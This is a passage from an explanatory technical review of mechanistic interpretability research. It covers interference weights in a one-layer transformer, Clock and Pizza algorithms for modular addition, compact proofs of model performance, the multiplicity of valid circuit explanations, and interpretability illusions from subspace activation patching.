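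A and B can be chosen to minimise either the difference between W and AB or the difference between their outputs on a sample of real text. When three-quarters of the entries were zero, the first version was closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 0.37 compared with 0.42, but the second predicted text better. The second version's few connections were in places where the model's activations are usually large.

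Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with their decomposition and retrained the nonzero entries. The resulting loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced performance, so those circuits failed the test of whether they were necessary. The decomposition's circuits passed that test on all four tasks. The comparison may be unfair to sparse training, because the researchers left out the limit on activations that Gao and colleagues had used.

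The units are not always easy to interpret. In a circuit for comparing years, the researchers examined six highly ranked units and linked four to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit has one meaning or works independently, because units that feed the same activation function can change one another's effects. Their tests used new prompts from the same tasks, and a circuit that followed the wrong pronoun rule in Drori's experiment would pass such a test.

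## A one-layer transformer written out as direct connections

A pruned circuit omits part of the network and a transcoder replaces part of it, so researchers have to check both against the original. They can avoid much of this checking if the transformer is small enough to rewrite as direct connections between its input tokens and the tokens it predicts. They do this by multiplying its matrices together, which doesn't change what the network computes.

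### Expanding a transformer into paths

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers. A matrix W_E turns the current token into a vector, and a matrix W_U turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The logits therefore all come from one table, W_U W_E, with an entry for each pair of current and next tokens. At best, this table can reflect how often one token follows another.

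An attention layer with *n* heads turns this into a product that expands into a sum. If there is no MLP and no layer normalization, and H_h stands for the operation of head *h*, then

W_U (I + H₁ + … + H_n) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H₁ W_E + … + W_U H_n W_E.

This step is called path expansion because each term follows one route from input to output. The first term is the direct path, in which the current token affects the logits without going through a head. Every other term depends on two tables. A head's query-key (QK) table gives the scores that determine how much one token attends to another. Its output-value (OV) table gives the change in every logit when the head attends fully to a given token.

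The entries of these tables are virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. These virtual weights connect readable tokens, while the original parameters connect unlabelled positions in lists of numbers.

The tables can explain some of the model's errors. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Its QK table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table makes "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV entries don't depend on the current token, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the expanded tables.

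But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV table has 2.5 billion entries. A reader also has to consider the QK entries together, because tokens compete for attention. If "keep" has a score of 3 and the only other token has a score of 0, "keep" gets 95 percent of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 6 reduces that to 5 percent, although no entry in any table has changed.

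### How virtual weights interfere

Every virtual weight describes a connection through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the tables have rows, so training can't set the entries independently. In the network with three features and two hidden units, W^T W is a table of virtual weights between features. Its entries of −1/2 arise only because three feature vectors have to fit in two dimensions.

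Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study such by-products, which they call interference weights. They consider two main definitions. Under the first, interference is any difference between the network's weights and those of a hypothetical larger network with room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The entries of −1/2 qualify under both. If all of them were 0, the network would return every input exactly.

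Interference can be too large to ignore. Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a known set of connections among 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. They describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns to rank the virtual weights in this toy model by importance. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so some of the lower-ranked weights were increasing the loss.

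### Six families of connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model, built at Anthropic, has four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalization, which would divide activations by a number that varies with the input, so multiplying its weight matrices gives the direct connections exactly.

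Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, the researchers described the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. The input to the expanded model is a token and its position in the text. The 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions make 5,120 sources in total. All the connections fall into six families.

| Family | What one weight describes | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The direct effect of a token or position on a logit | 21.0 |
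| Tokens→Features | The direct effect of a token or position on a feature | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | The effect of a feature on a logit | 16.8 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | The effect of an attended token or position on a logit, through one head | 83.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | The effect of an attended token or position on a feature, through one head | 83.9 |
| QK | The effect of a pair of tokens or positions on one head's attention score | 104.9 |

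The total is about 331 million, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model, because multiplying the matrices together produces larger ones. W_E and W_U contain about 2.1 million numbers between them, but their product has an entry for every pair of tokens, which makes 16.8 million. The same 2.1 million numbers determine all of these entries, so the larger table contains no new information.

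The transcoder only approximates the MLP. For each token, Turner and colleagues subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's real output, multiply the difference by W_U and add the result to the logits. With this correction, the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original. But the correction comes from running the original MLP, and none of the 331 million weights explains it.

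Shi and colleagues add that weights between transcoder features are properties of the transcoder. These weights describe the network only as well as the transcoder approximates it. The three families in the table that don't involve features make up 63 percent of the weights and don't have this problem.

### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the prediction, and none of them gives "E" its highest score. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The correct answer wins because it is the only token that scores fairly well on all three. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

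| Path | E | Mrs | ely | ATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| MLP | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If these were the only four tokens, softmax would give "E" a probability of 97 percent.

The scores on the direct path depend on both the token and its position. Among the weights from the token "IN" alone, the largest is the one to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Turner and colleagues attribute the weight's size to the shared dimensions of the residual stream, because training would have had no reason to make it large if each virtual weight could have been set separately. The direct path doesn't use the transcoder, so a poor choice of features can't be the cause.

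The network adds a large amount to the logit for "utions" after "IN", as the table of weights shows. But the other paths lower that logit enough to leave "utions" with very little probability, so a reader who predicted the network's behaviour from the largest entry in the table would be wrong.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find interference weights, Turner and colleagues measure two things about each weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. They estimate it as

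effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a),

where *a* lists the amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and Var_p(a) is the variance of these amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outputs with and without the weight.

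If a weight *w* affects only the logit of token *j*, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j),

where p_j is the probability of token *j* and *s* is the activation of the source. On the direct path, *s* is 1 when the source token is present and 0 otherwise. A large weight can therefore have little effect if its target is almost never plausible when its source is present.

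Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it harms them. For a weight that affects only token *j*,

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · c],

where *c* is 1 if *j* is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. When *w* is positive, the first term is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for the other tokens. The second term is the cost of removing it when *j* was correct.

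The next table applies these formulas to three invented weights on the direct path, averaging only over places where the source token is present. In each case the model gives the target the same probability every time.

| Weight | Probability of the target | How often the target is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00001 | Never | 0.00018 | −0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% of the time | 0.08 | 0.065 |
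| 1 | 0.2 | 5% of the time | 0.08 | −0.085 |

The first weight is the largest of the three but has hardly any effect, like the weight from "IN" to "utions". The other two are equal in size and effectiveness, but one helps and the other harms, because the model gives the third target more probability than it should. So effectiveness can show that a weight matters, but not whether it helps.

Turner and colleagues calculated the effectiveness of every weight over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes more data to measure, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and harms on others, and the measurement has to show which effect is larger. They measured it for the weights in their worked examples and for random samples.

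### Large weights that mislead and large weights that don't

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list, because its weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective ones. The top entries are now plausible capital-letter endings, with "T" first and "E" second. The two measures also have very different distributions. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

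But large weights are sometimes the ones that matter. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights make tokens such as "European" less likely. These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness barely changes the list.

In other cases, sorting by effectiveness only partly fixes the list. For example, a feature that responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moves these weights down, but some of the most harmful weights remain high on the list among the helpful ones.

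A fourth case shows that reading weights one at a time can be misleading. One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code that declare variables. Position in the text affects the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and never supplies more than about 30 percent of the input needed to activate the feature. Someone who looked only at the feature's largest positive inputs, which come from positions in the text, could wrongly conclude that it tracks position.

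The most useful inputs are instead the direct weights from newline and whitespace tokens, which are weakly positive for newlines and strongly negative for other whitespace. Both kinds of token attend to similar code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar input through attention. That input is enough to activate the feature on a newline, but on other whitespace the negative direct weight usually cancels it. The feature therefore detects newlines mainly because the direct path suppresses it on similar tokens. Searching for a large positive weight from the newline token would not have revealed this mechanism.

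To see how general these patterns are, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights drawn from all six families. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate effectiveness, but the most effective weights were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weight size separated helpful weights from harmful ones much less consistently.

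### How many weights remain

If most of the 331 million weights were interference, removing them could leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

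A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. If loss rises by 0.07 nats, the probability of the correct token falls by about 7 percent on geometric average. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level. However, even with 85 percent of its weights removed, the expanded model has 17 times as many weights as the original has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1 percent of the weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

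They also considered whether a better ranking of the weights could improve the result. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness, which would correspond to about 158 million weights in the whole model. This figure is hard to interpret because a weight with a negligible effect can easily have a slightly positive average by chance. But when the researchers counted only weights whose 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent of the sample were still helpful, which leaves tens of millions of weights to read in a one-layer model.

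Researchers could keep fewer weights if they accepted losing some helpful ones. In the sample, 2.43 percent of the weights supplied 90 percent of the total benefit, and 13.6 percent supplied 99 percent. In the whole model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for a model this small. Removing many weights at once could also have effects that don't appear when weights are removed one at a time.

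Both measures are averages over the training text, and the held-out text came from the same collection. A weight that never matters on this text could still matter on unusual inputs, so the pruned model might be a worse guide to those inputs than the full set of weights. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think safety research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

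### Searching for better units

Turner and colleagues suspect that no ranking of these weights would do much better, and that the problem is the units the weights connect. The transcoder still has several polysemantic features, and each attention head probably has several roles. Tokens may also be too fine a unit. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end a word each raise the logits of the same 1,000 tokens that begin a word, all by the same amount. Listing the token pairs takes a million weights. With a single unit for "the word has ended", the same computation takes 1,000 connections in and 1,000 out.

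Parameter decomposition, which splits the trained weights into components, is one way to search for such units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) sets out three requirements: the components should add up to the original weights, a few of them should be enough on any one input, and each should involve as few layers and independent directions as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a cheaper version. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of the simplest possible pieces,

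W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ.

Piece *c* measures how far the layer's input points along the direction v_c and writes that amount along the direction u_c. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The adversarial method of Bushnaq and colleagues builds on this version. They split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer language model into 38,912 pieces. Training left about 10,000 of these in use, and on average only 205 mattered at each token. These counts aren't directly comparable to the tens of millions, because each piece consists of at least 1,536 numbers and a list of pieces doesn't describe how they interact. The researchers say they have not yet explained the network's full computation, partly because they have not worked out how the pieces combine inside the MLP's activation function.

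The pieces reproduce the model well only when most of them are present. With all of them, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered at each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had already reached that loss after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The pieces judged not to matter can also have large effects in combination. A 20-step search for a damaging combination produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 320-step search produced one of 40.

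One result suggests that the method finds something in the network and doesn't just reflect the chosen settings. Shi and colleagues summarise a comparison in which the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew with the number available.

Changing the units may not remove interference either, because the pieces still communicate through the residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between the pieces to interfere in similar ways. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

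Olah and colleagues also question the assumption that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. Suppose a network has to double two features that are never active together, but has only one dimension to store them in. It can store one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, so that a single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own doubling component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4, but the network's actual weight is 2.

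## Modular addition: rival accounts of a fully known network

A one-layer language model still has tens of millions of weights to read after it is expanded into direct connections. A transformer trained only on modular addition is much easier to describe. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

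The short description "it adds modulo 113" is enough to predict this network's answer to nearly every possible input, without studying its weights. An account of the mechanism therefore has to be useful for something else, such as predicting how the network will behave if someone alters it, or proving with little computation that its answers are right.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to read two numbers from 0 to 112 and output their sum modulo 113. The network has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalization. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through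 the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. It represents a number *n* by the cosine and sine of *wn*, where *w* is 360° × *k*/113 and the whole number *k* is called a frequency. This places every number on a circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for *a* and *b* to get the point for their sum:

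cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output matrix then compares this point with the one for each possible answer *c*:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

With a modulus of 5 and a frequency of 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network would rotate by 216 degrees and then by 288. The total, 504 degrees, points in the same direction as 144 degrees, the angle for 2.

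| Answer c | 72° × (7 − c) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 360° | 1 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |

The correct answer leads by 0.69. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give a much smaller lead, because neighbouring points are about 3 degrees apart and the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

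### Ablation evidence and the course of training

The five-frequency formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. To check that the network depends on these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues removed them from the logits one at a time, and each removal raised the loss sharply. When they kept the five and removed everything else, the loss fell by 70 percent. They also projected the MLP's activations onto ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency, which halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

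The account also showed that the network began to use rotation long before it did well on test pairs, which could not be seen from the accuracy curve. Nanda and colleagues went back through the saved stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed. This loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with rotation. Test accuracy jumped later, while weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, was removing what remained of the memorised answers. But these measurements use the frequencies of the finished network, so they can only be made after training, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would happen.

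### The Pizza algorithm

The rotation formulas require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Attention can supply products because it multiplies one token's values by weights that depend on other tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention weights in some of these transformers, so that attention could only add the two numbers' vectors. One of the networks with fixed attention weights still answered every pair correctly. The researchers named its method Pizza and gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found.

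Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the direction of that line gives the answer. Finding it takes absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, instead of products. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor is small when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. If they are exactly opposite, the midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. The table applies both formulas to three pairs that add up to 2 modulo 5.

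| Pair | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza's lead over the next-best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The two accounts therefore predict different mistakes in a damaged network. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one of a network's circles, each corresponding to one frequency. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to zero for pairs separated by certain distances, as Pizza predicts. In the ordinary network, accuracy did not depend on the distance. With three circles, the fixed-attention network got 91.4 percent of pairs right and the ordinary network got all of them right.

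As the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, though some seemed to combine the two. Both methods need circles, but only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers they trained passed their strict test for circles. They left detailed analysis of the rest to future work.

### The MLP as an approximate integral

Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP mainly by its output, and Zhong and colleagues had checked its behaviour by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained in *Modular addition without black-boxes* how the MLP's neurons produce that output in networks with fixed attention.

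In their account, each neuron has its own angle φ, called its phase. Leaving out the factor for distance, the neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). It adds this activation, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the score of each answer *c*. When many neurons have evenly spread phases, their total approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

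A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to add up the areas of narrow rectangles, and each neuron contributes one rectangle. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases come close to the exact integral for 3 + 4 modulo 5:

| Answer c | Exact integral | Eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | −0.54 | −0.48 |

In the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the average error was between 3 and 5 percent at each of its four main frequencies. They trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the account requires, and another 27 each had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. In those 100 networks, the approximation errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of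 the frequencies.

Yip and colleagues then found that the logits of their supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better. Clock accounted for 98 percent of the variance and Pizza for 86 percent. They traced this to a weaker response, in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a correction proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which raises the correct answer's score where Pizza is weakest. For the three pairs in the Pizza table, adding 0.42 times this correction (an invented weight) changes the scores from 1.00, 0.81 and 0.31 to 0.58, 0.68 and 0.65. The distance between the two numbers then hardly matters, as in Clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with this relation to the main ones, but concluded that they contributed little to the network's final answers.

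Someone who classified this network by its logits alone would call it a Clock, even though its largest components follow Pizza.

### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms, and argue that both follow the same general plan. In this plan, a neuron at each frequency is active for a group of answers that lie close together on the circle. The output layer combines many such groups to single out one answer.

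They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks closely followed that pattern. On this view, Clock and Pizza can be two ways of carrying out the same plan, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

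Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that Clock does not arise naturally in trained networks. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs before ReLU. The inputs filled a disc, the shape that midpoints form, whereas they would have traced the edge of a circle if attention had already added the angles, as in Clock. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the inputs' variance. They found this in networks with fixed attention and in ordinary ones, including one of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across 703 trained networks, the neurons' phases were distributed almost identically with fixed and ordinary attention, though the small difference was statistically significant.

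This is good evidence that the two designs pass similar information to the MLP. However, the shared disc does not by itself explain why the networks made different mistakes when Zhong and colleagues removed circles. An experiment can settle whether two networks fail on the same pairs after the same change, but whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the term is meant to cover.

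Researchers who agree on a network's algorithm may still be unable to predict how the network responds to damage. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and varied the training rule. In one comparison, they changed only how strongly training adjusted each neuron in the first hidden layer. The networks learned the same rotation method, but ordinary training concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 of the layer's 256 neurons, while the altered rule spread it over about 254. The spread-out networks were more robust to the deletion of random neurons, and the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. The algorithm also doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces these to the random starting weights.

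### Understanding measured by the cost of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much an explanation adds to the equations. Researchers use the explanation to construct a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The explanation is good if the proof takes little computation and the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true one.

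The modulus-5 example shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. Without one, the only option is to run the network on all 25 pairs. If the scores follow the rotation formula, they depend only on a + b − c, so five cosines cover every pair, and the correct answer leads the next highest score by 0.69. A trained network follows the formula only approximately, but proving from the weights that no score is off by more than 0.34 would still guarantee a correct answer for every pair. This avoids only a little work here, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the modulus.

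Gross and colleagues tried the method on the task of finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The table shows three of their proofs.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed (%) |
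|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3 |
| The paths and how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2 |

Using the separate paths cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof needs even less computation, but it relies on less exact simplifications. One of its steps uses the fact that some quantities in the network barely change with one of their inputs. Without that step, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 34.9 percent for about the same amount of computation.

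A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the proof calculates its bound from the network's real weights. When Gross and colleagues compared networks under the same type of proof, the guarantees tended to be stronger where the simplified description of attention was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

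Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the MLP. They proved that the integral approximation is off by at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency, using a calculation that grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers. They count any bound below 100 percent as informative, so the explanation meets the standard. But the true error is 3 to 5 percent, and they attribute the difference to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors offset one another.

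Unexplained errors are also the main difficulty that Gross and colleagues report. A proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, much like the adversarial ablation of Bushnaq and colleagues. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the individual errors were small. But in the worst case these errors could reinforce one another, so the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. Larger models also pose a practical problem because, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out, researchers have so far written these proofs by hand.

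### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A compact proof can show that an explanation is useful, but not that it is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass standard tests on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

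They first listed the possible circuits and ran each without the rest of the network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in those 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can fit several labels because a label reduces its activation to "on" or "off". Suppose a neuron is known to compute A + B, where each input is 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5, and an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. Later neurons' labels must be consistent with this choice, but this still leaves hundreds of possibilities.

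Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they found 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few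 layers alone.

These totals partly reflect lenient tests. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers on its own, and Drori's unfaithful pruned circuits would also pass that test. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify anything it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because a completely different explanation might need only one more neuron.

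They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique. If several explanations predict what a network does and help people control it, any of them may be good enough. Physicists already use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

The reply is convincing when the rival explanations match on everything people want to predict. Clock and Pizza give the same answer to every sum, so either would satisfy someone who only wants to know the network's output. But they differ on which sums the network will get wrong after someone removes a circle, so anyone planning to make that change would need to know which account is right.

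Studies of larger models disagree about whether rival circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different components but the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its rival circuits functioned differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons from three families of language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

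## Subspace interventions and the dispute over what they show

Researchers often choose between rival explanations of a network by changing an activation and watching the output. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that such an intervention can change the output exactly as an explanation predicts even though the network never works that way on its own. The developers of the method they criticised replied that these effects are real discoveries, not illusions. Part of the dispute concerns a network with six weights, and both sides know all six.

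### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. In an example from Makelov and colleagues' *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are. Resample ablation, one way to fill in for deleted nodes in a circuit, is the same operation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this operation an interchange intervention.

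A whole component usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers also patch a single direction. Let v be a direction of length one, h the activation in the current run and h′ the activation in the other run. The patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v.

Along v it has the other run's value, and at right angles to v it is unchanged.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed, finds v by training. Researchers first propose a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as which of two names came first. They then keep the network's weights fixed and adjust v until patching along it changes the network's output as changing the variable would change the algorithm's. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test cases in which the two outputs agree. Patching a single neuron is a special case in which v is the neuron's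 own axis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out. A high score does not rule out other algorithms, since Méloux and colleagues matched two different algorithms to one small network.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

The six-weight network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Only h₃ appears to carry x through the network, because h₁ has an output weight of zero and h₂ is always zero.

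The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with the input 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, works as well as patching h₃. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs. Patching along it adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ has no effect on the output, but h₂ has a weight of 2, so the change in h₂ raises the output by 4. For any two inputs, patching from x′ into x gives the activation ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′.

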